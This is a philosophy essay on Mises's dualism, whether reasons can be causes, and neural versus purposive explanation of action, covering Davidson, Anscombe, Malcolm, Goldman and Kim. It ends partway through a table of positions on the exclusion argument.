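A shopkeeper differs from the chocolate machine in what he responds to. The machine responds only to weight and width, so a steel washer that matched a coin in both would work just as well. A shopkeeper who notices the washer will refuse it, because he is responding to what he takes the thing to be. A better machine could reject washers, and an even better one could reject good forgeries, but each would still be testing for some physical feature. A disc is money because people accept it in payment, and no feature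 of the disc alone guarantees that they will.

This argument would survive even if the argument from ignorance failed. Suppose that a neuroscientist could predict every movement and sound in a market from the state of the traders' brains and their surroundings, without ever using the concept of an offer. She could not work out from her predictions how many offers the traders had made that morning unless she knew which of those movements and sounds were offers. Mises would still be right that a science without the concept of meaning leaves out what economists study, however well it predicts the rest.

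But this conclusion is weaker than the claim that nothing connects the two kinds of explanation. Biologists also use many concepts that physicists do not need. They class tapeworms, mistletoe and cuckoos together as parasites, for example, which no physicist would do. Nobody infers a gulf between biology and physics from this, because in each case we can see how the physical details amount to living at another organism's expense. Someone who knew enough about the traders' brains, histories and customs might likewise see why a particular nod was an offer. The argument from meaning shows that we need purposive language to say what we want explained, but it leaves open whether the physical facts determine which purposes people have.

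Only part of Mises's dualism is therefore provisional. People will probably always need to speak of offers, aims and prices to study markets. But his claim that nothing connects these things with physical events described the science of his time, and he should have kept that qualifier throughout.

### Was Mises a materialist?

In *Svět a věda u Ludwiga von Misese*, a Czech essay on Mises's view of the world and of science, Špecián (2012) argues that Mises was a dualist about method and a materialist about what exists. Špecián separates three claims that materialists may make. The first is that the world consists entirely of elementary particles and what they compose. The second is that the language of physics could in principle describe all of it. The third is that talk of meaning and purpose is a distortion that science should eliminate. Neither of the later claims follows automatically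 from what precedes it, and Špecián thinks that Mises opposes only the third.

Špecián's evidence includes Mises's determinism and his account of how the mind evolved. Mises suggested that natural selection eliminated creatures whose basic ways of thinking did not fit the world. That account is hard to reconcile with a soul independent of the body. Špecián also quotes *Theory and History*, where Mises allows that natural science may one day describe the physical events in Newton's body that inevitably produced the theory of gravitation. Until then, Mises says, we have to be content with studying the history of ideas. On Špecián's reading, purposive explanation is the best method available for things too complex for physics to explain, and even a convinced materialist could use it.

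This explains a good deal, but Mises did attack materialism on grounds that go beyond method. If the brain produces ideas as the liver produces gall, he wrote, then we can no more distinguish true ideas from false ones than true gall from false gall. Descartes's geometry would be no better than a dull student's exam paper, since material causes produced both. The argument is weak, because whether Descartes's theorems are true depends on geometry, not on what went on in his head when he thought of them. It is also awkward for Mises, who believed that everyone's ideas are the inevitable product of the history of the universe but still thought some of them were true.

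Špecián concedes that Mises never declared himself a materialist. The evidence from determinism is also weaker than the evidence from evolution, because a determinist need not be a materialist, and Mises warned readers to distinguish the two. He calls the mind invisible and intangible, but also an inherent part of the universe. He seems to have rejected the idea that the mind comes from outside nature, without committing himself on whether everything in nature is physical.

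### The dispute about a priori knowledge

Mises's view of economics also went well beyond dualism. He held that people can know the theorems of praxeology *a priori*, by reasoning from the concept of action, and that no observation could refute them. Economics would then be certain in the way geometry is, while still being about real buyers and sellers.

Mises's statements about whether a priori reasoning yields only tautologies are hard to reconcile. In the second chapter of *Human Action*, he complains that philosophers wrongly dismiss logic, mathematics and praxeology as mere tautologies, statements that only repeat what their terms already contain. A few pages later, he says that a priori reasoning can produce nothing except tautologies. Scheall (2024), in *The Vacuity of Ludwig von Mises's Apriorism*, finds inconsistencies within and between Mises's writings on method, and blames them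 for confusion among later commentators.

The word "mere" probably keeps Mises from contradicting himself here. He says that Pythagoras's theorem is already implicit in the axioms of geometry, but that people learned something when they proved it. This explains how a deduction can teach us something new, but not how we know that its starting point is true of anyone. Mises's answer is that it is self-evident that people act. He adds that action and reason have the same source, so reasoning about action is the mind's knowledge of its own workings. He also appeals to natural selection, which is odd because his science is supposed to need no support from experience.

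Mises's followers have defended the doctrine in different ways. According to *Was Mises Right?* (Boettke and Leeson 2006), Murray Rothbard defended it on slightly different grounds from Mises. Špecián reports Rothbard's view that the axiom that people act could be considered empirical, in a broad sense, without much loss. Linsbichler observes that members of the Austrian School, Mises's tradition in economics, differ considerably in how far they accept a priori theory, and that even a single author's position may vary from one work to another.

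Lopez and Esfeld (2025) defend dualism without the appeal to ignorance. They argue that the methods of empirical science do not extend to human action, because we need a normative stance to identify something as the expression of an intentional action. This roughly means treating a person as someone who can have good or bad reasons for what he does. They combine this argument with the apriorism of Mises and Rothbard. Their dualism would be permanent, since no brain scan could make the stance unnecessary. But their argument has the same limit as the argument about offers, because we may need the stance to recognise what people are doing even if the physical facts already determine what they are doing.

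The outcome of this dispute matters little to whether anything connects explanations by physical causes with explanations by human purposes. One can accept that the study of action needs its own methods and still think that economists should test their theories by observation.

### How Mises differs from Kant

Kant draws the line between desire and duty, so he would presumably have put most of economics on the side of nature. Mises separates desire, valuation and the choice of means from physics and physiology, which makes his division close to the one between purposive and mechanistic explanation. Duty has no special place in his scheme. In praxeology, a witness who tells the truth because he ought to and one who tells it for a reward are both pursuing ends.

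Kant and Mises both thought that someone who knew enough could predict whatever a person does. But Mises rejected the idea that a person's character has a free ground outside time. He wrote that decisions do not drop into the universe from outside. He used "free will" to mean that people can resist their impulses and choose between ends, and that nobody can trace their ideas to definite external causes. Mises says that once a historian has listed everything that influenced Caesar, the only remaining explanation for why he crossed the Rubicon is that he was Caesar. Mises thought that heredity and experience had made Caesar who he was. Kant could not accept that as the whole explanation, because he thought that people are to blame for their characters.

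Kant and Mises also disagree about what could connect the two kinds of explanation. Kant's claim concerns what ought to happen, so no discovery about the brain would change it. Mises said only that nobody could yet see a connection, and he would have to withdraw that remark if neuroscientists learned to derive a man's valuations from the state of his brain and his surroundings.

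## Whether reasons are causes

Mises took his idea of understanding from German writers who had defended it against the kind of explanation physicists use. In the 1890s the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote that we explain nature but understand mental life. He thought that a historian knows from her own experience how an insult leads to a quarrel, while a physicist has to guess what connects a flash with a bang.

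The sociologist Max Weber agreed that students of society have to understand what people mean by their actions, but he did not think this was enough. A man chopping wood may be working for a wage, storing fuel for the winter or working off his anger. Each motive makes sense of the chopping, but Weber considered each a hypothesis until there was evidence that it had caused the chopping. He wanted interpretations to be causal explanations as well, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether they can be.

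### Laws or good reasons

In 1942 the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that historians explain an event only if they rely on laws, as physicists do. William Dray called this the covering-law model in *Laws and Explanation in History* and argued against it throughout the book. On Hempel's account, a complete explanation consists of general laws and statements that certain events occurred. Both must be well supported by evidence, and together they must logically entail that the event being explained occurred. Malcolm's neural explanation of the man on the ladder has this form.

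Historians rarely state such laws. Hempel thought the laws were either too familiar to mention or too hard to state exactly, and he called what historians write an "explanation sketch", which further research could fill in. Karl Popper, who claimed to have proposed this account of explanation first, said that if we explain Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon by his ambition and energy, we rely on some trivial psychological generalisations. These are not easy to state, since many ambitious and energetic generals have not acted as Caesar did.

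Dray thought that a historian instead works out what Caesar wanted and how he saw his situation, and shows that, given these, crossing was the appropriate thing to do. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) compares the two schemes. In Hempel's, the agent was in a situation of a certain kind; he was rational; any rational agent in such a situation will probably do x; so he did x. In Dray's, the agent was in that kind of situation; in such a situation, the thing to do is x; so he did x.

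Hempel objected that Dray's second premise states a norm, and that a norm cannot explain why anyone actually did anything. This seems right, since a man who wants his hat back may not climb the ladder even if climbing it is the thing to do.

But Donald Davidson criticized Hempel's premise about rational agents in a 1976 paper included in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). If rationality is a trait that people have in different degrees, explanations by reasons don't need it, because people act for reasons even when they are quite mad. If it means only that this man will act on these beliefs and desires at this moment, nobody can test the law, since the only evidence that he was rational in this sense is that he acted. Nor is there a law that people do whatever they have some reason to do. Davidson guessed that they do only a tiny fraction of these things.

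*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (2021), an essay on Dray, points out that historians can use rough generalisations about people without accepting Hempel's model. But neither scheme explains why the man climbed, when he could have had the same reasons and stayed where he was.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (first published in 1957), Elizabeth Anscombe asks what makes something a person does intentional. Her answer is that the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can sincerely reply that he didn't know he was doing it, or if he knows of it only by observation, as he might know that his gut is moving his lunch along. It also does not apply to the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep. They know of the jerk without looking, but would have to investigate to find its cause.

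Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects go unnoticed until they are incurable, and the man knows this. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the people in the house. He is also casting a shadow on some rocks, making the pump click, and producing certain substances in his nerve fibres.

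We can find out which of these things he is doing intentionally by asking him why he is doing them. He would say that he is moving his arm because he is pumping, that he is pumping to fill the cistern, and that he wants to fill it to poison the inhabitants. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these answers put many of the true descriptions of his action in an order. We can often continue the series into the future, to what he hopes will happen once the inhabitants are dead.

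The series does not include what happens in his nerve fibres. If a physiologist asks him why he is producing those substances in them, he will say that he had no idea he was. For Anscombe, a neural description and a purposive one can both be true of the same action, but the action is intentional only under the purposive one. *Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, applies the same point to blame. If someone throws a baseball and breaks a window, we need to ask whether he knew, or should have known, that "breaking a window" was a true description of what he was doing.

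Anscombe also gives a test for whether the man is pumping in order to fill the cistern. He must treat the statement that pumping will not fill it as incompatible with his intention. If we tell him that the pipe has burst, and he believes us but carries on exactly as before, he is not pumping to fill the cistern, even if he says he is.

According to Anscombe, people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. This is easy to believe of moving an arm, which a person can do in the dark, but harder to believe of filling a cistern, since the pipe may have burst without the person knowing. Anscombe compared this kind of knowledge with a shopping list. If butter is on the list and the shopper brings home margarine, the mistake is in the shopping, whereas if a detective following him writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's record.

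The comparison shows clearly how an intention differs from a prediction, but it does not explain how the man can know that the cistern is filling when this depends on a pipe he can't see. Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may doubt that the tenth is legible, yet if it is, he has made it intentionally. It therefore seems that people who act intentionally usually have the knowledge Anscombe describes, but that they can act intentionally without it.

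Anscombe did not think of an intention as an earlier mental event that sets the arm moving. To discover a person's intention, we ask what they are doing and what for, not what happened just before.

### Must a cause be independent of its effect?

Several philosophers under Wittgenstein's influence went further and argued that reasons could not be causes. The best-known argument appears in A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961). It starts from Hume's view that a cause and its effect are distinct, so we can learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody could work out from the look of a match that striking it will produce a flame. But when a man intends to raise his arm, we cannot even say what his intention is without mentioning the raising of his arm. Melden concluded that the connection between intention and act is logical and therefore not causal.

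Davidson replied in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that logical connections hold between descriptions, whereas causal connections hold between events, which we can describe in many ways. If a storm caused a flood, we can call the storm "the cause of the flood". The sentence "the cause of the flood caused the flood" is then true by logic, but the storm still caused the flood. In any case, wanting to turn on a light does not entail turning it on. The man on the ladder could want and intend to fetch his hat, but slip on the first rung.

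Melden also argued that a reason explains an action by redescribing it. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal, we see the movement as a signal. Only one event seems to be involved, and an event cannot cause itself. But people often redescribe events in terms of their causes. When we call an injury a burn, we say that heat caused it, without inferring that the heat and the injury were the same event.

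Georg Henrik von Wright's version, in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), is harder to answer because it concerns how we could check a causal claim. We establish that the man intends to get his hat by watching what he does, or by asking him and taking his answer as sincere, which means treating the answer as another intentional act. But we need to know what he intends before we can establish that he is climbing to get his hat and not sleepwalking. Since we cannot establish either the intention or the act without relying on the other, von Wright thought that we could not treat the intention as the cause and the act as the effect. Margolis (1991), in *Farewell to Davidson's theory of action*, prefers von Wright to Davidson and is unconvinced that reasons can, in some circumstances, be separated from actions as causes are from effects.

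Doctors were once in a similar position with measles. They counted an illness as measles only if a certain infectious agent had caused it, and they knew the agent only by the illness. The agent still caused the illness. Von Wright also made a concession that seems to undermine his argument. He allowed that an assassin who has resolved to shoot a tyrant could stand in front of him with a loaded revolver and do nothing, although nothing prevents the assassin from shooting and he has not changed his mind. Von Wright also allowed that the intention entails the act only when we look back on an act that has already taken place. If a man can have the intention and not act, the two are distinct enough for one to cause the other.

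### What "because" adds

These replies show only that reasons could be causes. Davidson's argument that they are causes begins with what he calls a *primary reason*, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. The attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing fancy. A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Suppose someone flips a switch to turn on the light and thereby alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, but his wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler.

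Suppose the man on the ladder wants his hat and also wants to look into his neighbour's garden, which he knows he can see from the roof. Either reason would make sense of the climb, but he climbs only for the hat. Davidson's explanation is that the desire for the hat, together with the belief about the ladder, caused the climb, and the curiosity about the garden did not. The fit between reason and action cannot explain the difference, because both reasons fit the action equally well.

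The circumstances surrounding an action can give a person a reason for it without showing that he acted on that reason. Melden could say that they settle the matter in his example, where a driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows how, and raises his arm. But all of this could also be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave to a friend.

Davidson's view also explains how people can be mistaken about their own motives. He imagines someone who poisons Charles and says he is doing it to save Charles pain, but who also wants Charles out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive made him do it, and on the causal view this is an ordinary mistake about causes.

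If Davidson is right, neither Hempel nor Dray had the whole answer. We can know that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Davidson agrees with Hume that causes require laws, but he argues that the law may describe the events in different terms from ours. Suppose Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13. The event reported on page 5 caused the one reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on page 5. Similarly, the laws that connect reasons to actions may not be stated in terms of wants and beliefs.

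*Reasons, actions, and the will* reports that many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, that people now often regard the opposite view as obvious, and that Davidson deserves most of the credit for the change. Davidson claims only that causation is the best account of the "because" linking a reason to an action as long as nobody has a satisfactory alternative, so his argument is not a proof. It would also be a problem for him if a reason could cause the action it recommends without being the agent's reason for it.

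### The climber

Davidson himself described such a case in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. He did not choose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

This is a *deviant causal chain*, a case in which the right causes produce the right result in the wrong way. The climber had a reason to loosen his hold, and it caused him to loosen it, but he did not let go for that reason or any other. According to Brewer, even when a belief or desire both causes what someone does and makes it rational, a further condition may be needed for him to count as acting for that reason. Davidson had used causation to explain what it is to act because of a reason, so he has to add that the reason must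 cause the action "in the right way".

David Armstrong proposed the first repair, which requires the chain to follow, at least roughly, the agent's own reasoning about how to get what he wants. This rules out Daniel Bennett's example of a man who shoots at his enemy and misses widely, but the noise stampedes some wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman's reasoning involved a bullet hitting his enemy, not a stampede. (Bennett was a student of Davidson's, and according to Lepore and Ludwig, Davidson came to doubt the orthodox view that reasons could not be causes while reading Bennett's dissertation.) But Armstrong's condition does not help with the climber, because his chain goes wrong before his hands move, and people do not plan how their wants will act on their nerves.

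Davidson saw that the same problem would recur even if the desire to be rid of the weight had to cause an intention to let go, and that intention had to cause the letting go. The climber might form the intention and be so horrified at himself that he loses his grip before he can carry it out.

We can't rule this out simply by requiring the intention to cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between, because many neural and muscular events always come between an intention and a movement. We would have to say which of these events belong to the normal route. Defining them as the ones through which a person acts would be circular. Physiologists could list them, but their list, though it may be right for human beings, would not tell us what acting for a reason is, and a creature with different nerves might act for reasons too.

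A more promising repair for the causal theorist is to require that the intention control the movement throughout, so that a different intention would have produced a suitably different movement. This adapts Harry Frankfurt's argument that a movement is an action if the agent guides it, whatever its earlier causes. A climber who is letting go on purpose will tighten his hands again if his companion finds a foothold or if he changes his mind, whereas the unnerved climber's hands will go on slipping.

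This seems to handle the climber's case correctly, but it raises two problems. First, some movements are guided, but not by the agent, as when our pupils adjust to the light, so we need to know when the guidance is the agent's own. Second, the account no longer relies on the bare fact that a reason caused an action, which was the attraction of Davidson's reply to Melden.

Davidson despaired of spelling out "the right way". He still thought his account achieved something, because it explains acting with an intention in terms of beliefs, desires, movements and the causal relations between them, without mysterious acts of will. This is a claim about what exists and does not define acting with an intention. Someone with a full list of the climber's mental states and what they caused could not tell from the list whether he had dropped his companion on purpose.

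### Explaining by ends without causes

In *Teleological Realism* (2005), Scott Sehon draws a more radical conclusion from cases like the climber. He argues that explanations by purpose are not causal at all, and that philosophers should stop trying to make them causal. When we say that the man climbed in order to get his hat, we say what his behaviour was directed at. We find this out by asking which goal makes the best sense of what he did and of what he would have done in other circumstances. He would have stayed on the ground if the hat had blown down again, and he would have climbed even if a hedge had hidden the neighbour's garden, so his goal was to get the hat rather than to see the garden. The climber's slipping hands were not directed at anything, because they would have slipped even if slipping had been no use to him.

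Alfred Mele challenged this by repeating Davidson's question. He described a man, Al, who has two reasons to mow his lawn one morning: it is a convenient time, and he wants to get back at a neighbour who woke him with her mower. Al mows for only one of these reasons, and Mele asked what makes this true if nothing about causes does. Sehon can point to what Al would have done if the neighbour had been away. But that also needs explaining, and the obvious explanation is that a desire for revenge was or was not causing him to mow.

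In another of Mele's cases, a man called Norm, like Malcolm's man, intends to climb a ladder to get his hat. Martians read his mind, shut down the part of his brain that would start the climb, and use rays to move his limbs up the ladder exactly as he had intended. Norm thinks he is climbing. His movements suit his goal, and they would suit a different goal if he had one, since the Martians keep track of what he wants. But Mele says Norm is not climbing the ladder, because the Martians are moving him up it.

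A defender of Sehon can reply that whether Norm climbs the ladder depends on what the Martians would do if his intentions changed. If they would keep moving him up the ladder after he had lost interest in the hat, the movements serve their purposes and not his. If they would always do whatever he intended, they are more like an elaborate artificial limb, and perhaps he does climb. The reply is reasonable, but it makes Norm's agency depend on how his intentions and the Martians' work together to produce the movements, which looks like a causal matter.

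Carl Ginet has proposed another non-causal answer, that the intention accompanying an action settles which reason the agent acted for. If the man intends, as he climbs, to get his hat by this very climb, then he is climbing for the hat, whatever caused the climb. But Norm also has such an intention while the Martians move him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2002 survey of theories of action still called the causal view dominant, and these cases suggest why it has lasted. Sehon describes well how people work out one another's purposes, but he has not shown that their conclusions could be true regardless of what caused the movements. Causal theorists also have a problem, since they have not managed to say which causes make a movement purposive without relying on the idea of an agent who controls it.

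### Anomalous monism

Davidson's answers to Hempel and Melden left him with a puzzle about laws, which he took up in *Mental Events* (1970). He opened it with Kant's remark that philosophy can give up neither nature nor freedom, and said that if we put "anomaly", failure to fall under a law, in place of freedom, we have his own problem. (Unlike Kant, he had all beliefs and desires in mind, and not only moral reasons.) Three principles seem to conflict:

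- some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes;
- where one event causes another, a strict law covers them;
- no strict laws exist by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Suppose the man's decision to fetch his hat causes his foot to rise. By the second principle, a strict law covers the decision and the movement. By the third, that law cannot be stated in terms of decisions. Davidson thought that only physics could provide a closed system of strict laws, so the law must be physical. The decision must therefore have a physical description, and an event with a physical description is a physical event. The same reasoning applies to every mental event that has a physical cause or effect.

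Davidson called this view *anomalous monism*. It is monism because each of these mental events is a physical event, and anomalous because no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. The view identifies this particular decision with some event in the man's brain, which leaves room for multiple realisation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, earlier philosophers who identified mind and brain had thought they needed evidence of regular correlations between the two, but Davidson based the identity on the absence of strict correlations.

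The weak point in this deduction is the claim that physics forms a closed system. Davidson meant each of his principles to be acceptable to some kind of dualist, but a dualist who thinks that minds affect matter will deny that physics is closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* argues that this assumption threatens both the monism and the denial of strict laws. The deduction is therefore more persuasive to people who already accept that physics is closed.

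Davidson argues that there are no strict laws about beliefs and desires. He first considers attempts to define a belief by behaviour. We might say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when we ask him. But the answer shows this only if he understands English, means to answer the question and is not joking. Each condition we add brings in another mental state, and Davidson thought that the list of conditions would never be complete.

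Davidson's main argument compares beliefs with lengths. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. If our measurements seemed to show otherwise, we might blame the measurements or decide that the rods had bent, but if we gave up the principle we would no longer be talking about length. Davidson thinks that rationality has a similar role in talk about the mind. We cannot assign beliefs and desires to someone one at a time, because each gets its content from its place among the others. If we found no coherent pattern in them, we could not say that the person had those beliefs and desires, or even that the person was making mistakes.

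We attribute beliefs and intentions to people partly by working out what would make their behavior rational, but physicists do not describe brain states this way. Davidson thought this difference ruled out strict laws connecting the two. Suppose a scanner has always found state q in people who intend to fetch a hat, and now finds it in a man on a ladder. He carries a bucket and a trowel, says he is going to clean the gutter, cleans it, and leaves the hat where it is. We would conclude that he had intended to clean the gutter, and that the rule about q has an exception. Rough rules allow such exceptions, but Davidson denied that anyone could refine them into strict laws while still talking about beliefs and intentions.

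Davidson himself said that nothing in this argument deserved to be called a proof, and a standard of correctness does not rule out a tight connection with physical facts. We say that a calculator adds only if its answers largely agree with arithmetic, which is not a physical standard, yet an engineer who understands the circuit can show that it will add. Davidson's best reply is that we can write down the rules of addition completely, whereas nobody can write down everything that makes a set of beliefs and desires reasonable. That is plausible, but it may show only that laws connecting beliefs and desires with physical facts would be too complicated for anyone to state.

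If Davidson is right, someone who knew the entire physical history of the world could not, from that knowledge alone, predict or explain a single decision as a decision. He accepts that the mental depends on the physical and that the two interact causally, but he denies that strict laws connect them or that mental descriptions can be derived from physical ones.

Critics doubt that Davidson is entitled to say that reasons influence actions. A hurricane reported on page 5 of a newspaper may cause a catastrophe, but its being reported there has nothing to do with the catastrophe. On Davidson's view, a man's decision to fetch his hat can make his foot rise, but the law connecting the two events involves only the decision's physical properties. Its being a decision to fetch a hat seems to have no more effect than the page number. Davidson replied that events cause one another however we describe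 them, so it is a mistake to ask which of their properties produced the effect.

This reply fits badly with Davidson's own argument against Melden and Dray, where he insisted that a reason must do more than make sense of an action. According to the reply, the man's desire for his hat makes sense of the climb because it is a desire for the hat, but it causes the climb because of its physical properties. We can ask how these two facts are connected, much as Davidson asked what made the hat, and not the garden, the man's reason.

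Davidson later appealed to supervenience, the view that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. If the man had not wanted his hat, something physical about him or his surroundings would also have been different, and his foot might have stayed on the ground. But this does not show that the desire helped to move his foot. A car's shadow also cannot differ unless the car, the light or the road differs, and the shadow does not help to move the car. The exclusion argument, that a mental cause adds nothing when a physical cause is sufficient, raises a similar doubt without relying on Davidson's view of laws.

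## Whether a movement can have both a neural and a purposive explanation

Malcolm argued that if physiologists could explain every movement of the man on the ladder by the state of his nerves, it would be false that he climbed because he wanted his hat. Nobody has such a theory. It would explain and predict every movement of a human body that no outside force produces, and treat the body as a causal system as complete as a petrol engine. Malcolm called the claim that some such theory is true *mechanism*.

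### Malcolm's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A complete neural theory gives a sufficient cause for every movement the man makes on the ladder, and desires and intentions do not appear in it.
2. Given his neural states, he would therefore have moved up the ladder in exactly the same way whatever he wanted or intended.
3. One thing causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first.
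4. So his desire for the hat did not cause his movements, and the same is true of every other desire and movement.
5. A purposive explanation of a movement is true only if the desire or intention was a cause, in the broad sense of something that helps to explain the movement.
6. So if the neural theory is true, no purposive explanation of a movement is true.

Malcolm compares the nerves with hidden machinery. A man turns a knob and the door opens, but an electric mechanism in the door opened it at that moment. Turning the knob had nothing to do with it, so we can no longer say that he opened the door. If another mechanism turned the knob, he did not turn the knob either. He could still say that he moved his hand, except that the neural theory explains that motion without reference to his intention. But Malcolm assumes what is in dispute. The electric mechanism would have opened the door even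 if the man had not wanted it open, whereas we do not yet know whether the events in his nerves would also have occurred without that desire.

Malcolm then argues that a mechanist has to deny that people have desires at all. He thinks it is true by the meaning of the words that someone who wants something, believes an act is necessary to get it and faces no obstacle of any kind will perform the act. If he does not, we say that he did not really want it. No experiment could refute this principle, so a neural theory could show only that it applies to nobody. Malcolm rejects the idea that people might have desires that never affect what they do as incoherent.

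He also uses the principle to deny that neural laws could be more basic than explanations by purpose. Suppose that going without food for a certain time always makes people hungry, but only because it starves their cells. The connection between fasting and hunger would then fail if fasting did not starve their cells. A principle that is true by virtue of its meaning cannot fail, so it cannot depend on a law of nature in this way.

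This seems right about the principle, but it shows little about the man. Bachelors are unmarried under any marriage laws, but whether a particular man is a bachelor depends on those laws. Similarly, whether a particular man wants his hat may depend entirely on his nerves.

*Malcolm's Argument*, a set of university teaching notes, uses this claim about basic laws to reconstruct the conflict between the two explanations, and extends the argument to machines. On this reconstruction, no machine could act autonomously, because everything a machine does has the equivalent of a neural explanation. If the point about bachelors is correct, this version of the argument fails for machines as well as for people. Malcolm's main argument doesn't need the claim about basic laws, because it relies on what the man would have done without his desire.

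### Asserting mechanism

Malcolm also argues that nobody can consistently assert mechanism. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, so if mechanism rules out intentions, asserting it provides a counterexample. On that view, nobody could have a reason for asserting it either, since saying something for a reason also means saying it intentionally.

Mechanism does not contradict itself, and Malcolm accepts that the universe might have contained only creatures of which it was true. He compares it with the statement "I am unconscious", which nobody can truly make about himself, although others can truly say that he is unconscious. But nobody can consistently assert that mechanism is true of everyone. A speaker can avoid the inconsistency only by exempting himself, which means believing that he is the only creature with intentions.

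Both paradoxes follow only if a complete neural explanation excludes intentions, so they cannot support that assumption. Someone who thinks his neurons caused his speech and that he also spoke for good reasons can assert mechanism without inconsistency. Malcolm says that the paradoxes do not prove mechanism false. In a postscript he adds that he is not entirely convinced of his main conclusion, and that publishing the paper may be worthwhile if it provokes a convincing defence of the opposite view.

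He still felt that sounds stop seeming like speech when we think of them as having neural causes, especially if we imagine a technician controlling them. He had described a boy who seems to run after a ball while a technician steers the boy's limbs through his nervous system. But this example may be persuasive because of the technician. The technician has purposes of his own and could make the boy run whether or not the boy wanted the ball, just as Mele's Martians could move the man up the ladder whether or not he wanted to climb it. Neurons have no purposes that could replace the boy's.

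In *How is mechanism conceivable?* (1985), Charles Taylor, whose work Malcolm drew on, compares the problem with Kant's antinomies. People ordinarily see no limit to what physiology can explain about them, but they are alarmed by what a complete explanation would show.

### Goldman's reply

In a 1969 reply to Malcolm, Alvin Goldman agreed that a cause must be necessary for its effect, except in cases of overdetermination, where an event has two causes and either would have been enough. But he denied that desires become unnecessary if neural states are sufficient.

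Goldman's point is logically correct. Suppose that state q of the man's brain is sufficient to make him climb. His brain could not be in state q without blood, so he would not have climbed without blood, even though q was sufficient. If he could not have been in state q without wanting his hat, the desire was necessary as well. Malcolm's conclusion that the man would have climbed whatever he wanted therefore does not follow from the neural theory alone.

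One possible explanation for why the brain state and the desire go together is that they are identical. Malcolm thought this was either meaningless, because nobody could discover an intention at a place in the brain, or hopeless, because nobody could explain how two such different properties could be one. But Goldman's reply does not require them to be identical, only that the brain state would have been absent if the desire had been absent.

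*Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* supports this with a modest form of physicalism. If the man is made entirely of physical parts, his wanting the hat presumably corresponds, at least on this occasion, to some complex arrangement of them. Without the desire, certain events in his body would not have occurred, and his arms and legs would not have moved as they did. The neural explanation does not mention the desire, but that does not mean he would have moved the same way without the desire.

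The same paper also argues that the two explanations cannot compete, because intentions explain actions and neural events explain movements. It claims that an intention as such could not make a muscle contract, since muscles do not understand anything. This argument is less convincing, because climbing a ladder consists largely of moving one's limbs, and if the intention had nothing to do with those movements, it is hard to see how it could explain the climb. In *On Kim's exclusion principle*, Campbell and Moore (2009) considered several versions of the reply that the two explanations explain different things, and found none of the standard ones entirely successful.

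### Kim's exclusion arguments

Goldman showed that the two explanations might both be true. In a 1989 paper, which he reprinted in a collection as *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993), Jaegwon Kim asked how they would then be related. He proposed that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. In the abstract of the Spanish version, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), he says that the same behaviour can have both a purposive and a mechanistic explanation, but that at least one of them must depend on the other or be incomplete.

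Kim thought having too many explanations of an event is unstable. Suppose a driver hears that his car went off the road because the brakes failed, and also because there was ice. He will want to know whether the two causes combined or either alone would have been enough.

The principle depends on the word "complete", which Kim declined to define. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, argues that if a complete cause includes everything that contributed to an effect, there can be only one by definition, and even a dualist could accept the principle. Beakley concludes that Kim must mean a sufficient condition. But then some events do have two complete causes. Faulty wiring and a lightning strike may each be enough to start the same fire, and two assassins may each fire a fatal shot at the same man. Kim was willing to make an exception for such coincidences, but he found it absurd to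 suppose that every human action has two causes of this kind.

Kim's claim also excludes only explanations that are independent of each other. The paper *Mechanism and purpose* argues that biology refutes Kim, because a mechanism can explain an effect while a goal explains the means to it, and neither explanation can replace the other. Kim could accept that neither is replaceable if the means serve the goal only because of how the mechanism works. The purposive explanation would then be useful, but it would depend on the mechanistic one.

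His view later became stricter. According to Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, Kim did not at first exclude mental causes that depended on a sufficient physical cause, but by 2005 he did, on the ground that the physical cause is sufficient by itself. This later argument has four premises:

- **Causal closure:** every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
- **Distinctness:** a desire is not identical with any physical state.
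- **Exclusion:** if an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes the event, except in cases of overdetermination.
- **No systematic overdetermination:** people's movements do not regularly have two sufficient causes.

It follows that the man's desire for his hat did not cause his movements.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, illustrates the exclusion premise with a boy in Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. At dawn the boy stands in his grandparents' cupola giving orders, and he thinks they make the windows light up, the courthouse clock boom and the sun rise. We know they don't, because the clock's wheels and clapper, for example, are enough to make it boom. But the boy's nerves and muscles are also enough to make his finger point at the sunrise, so by the same reasoning his decision to point is irrelevant too.

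The main positions differ over which part of the argument to reject:

| Position | What it rejects | What this means for the man on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Distinctness | His wanting the hat is a physical state, and causes whatever that state causes |
| Epiphenomenalism | The belief that desires cause movements; it accepts the whole argument | He wants his hat, but this has no effect on his limbs |
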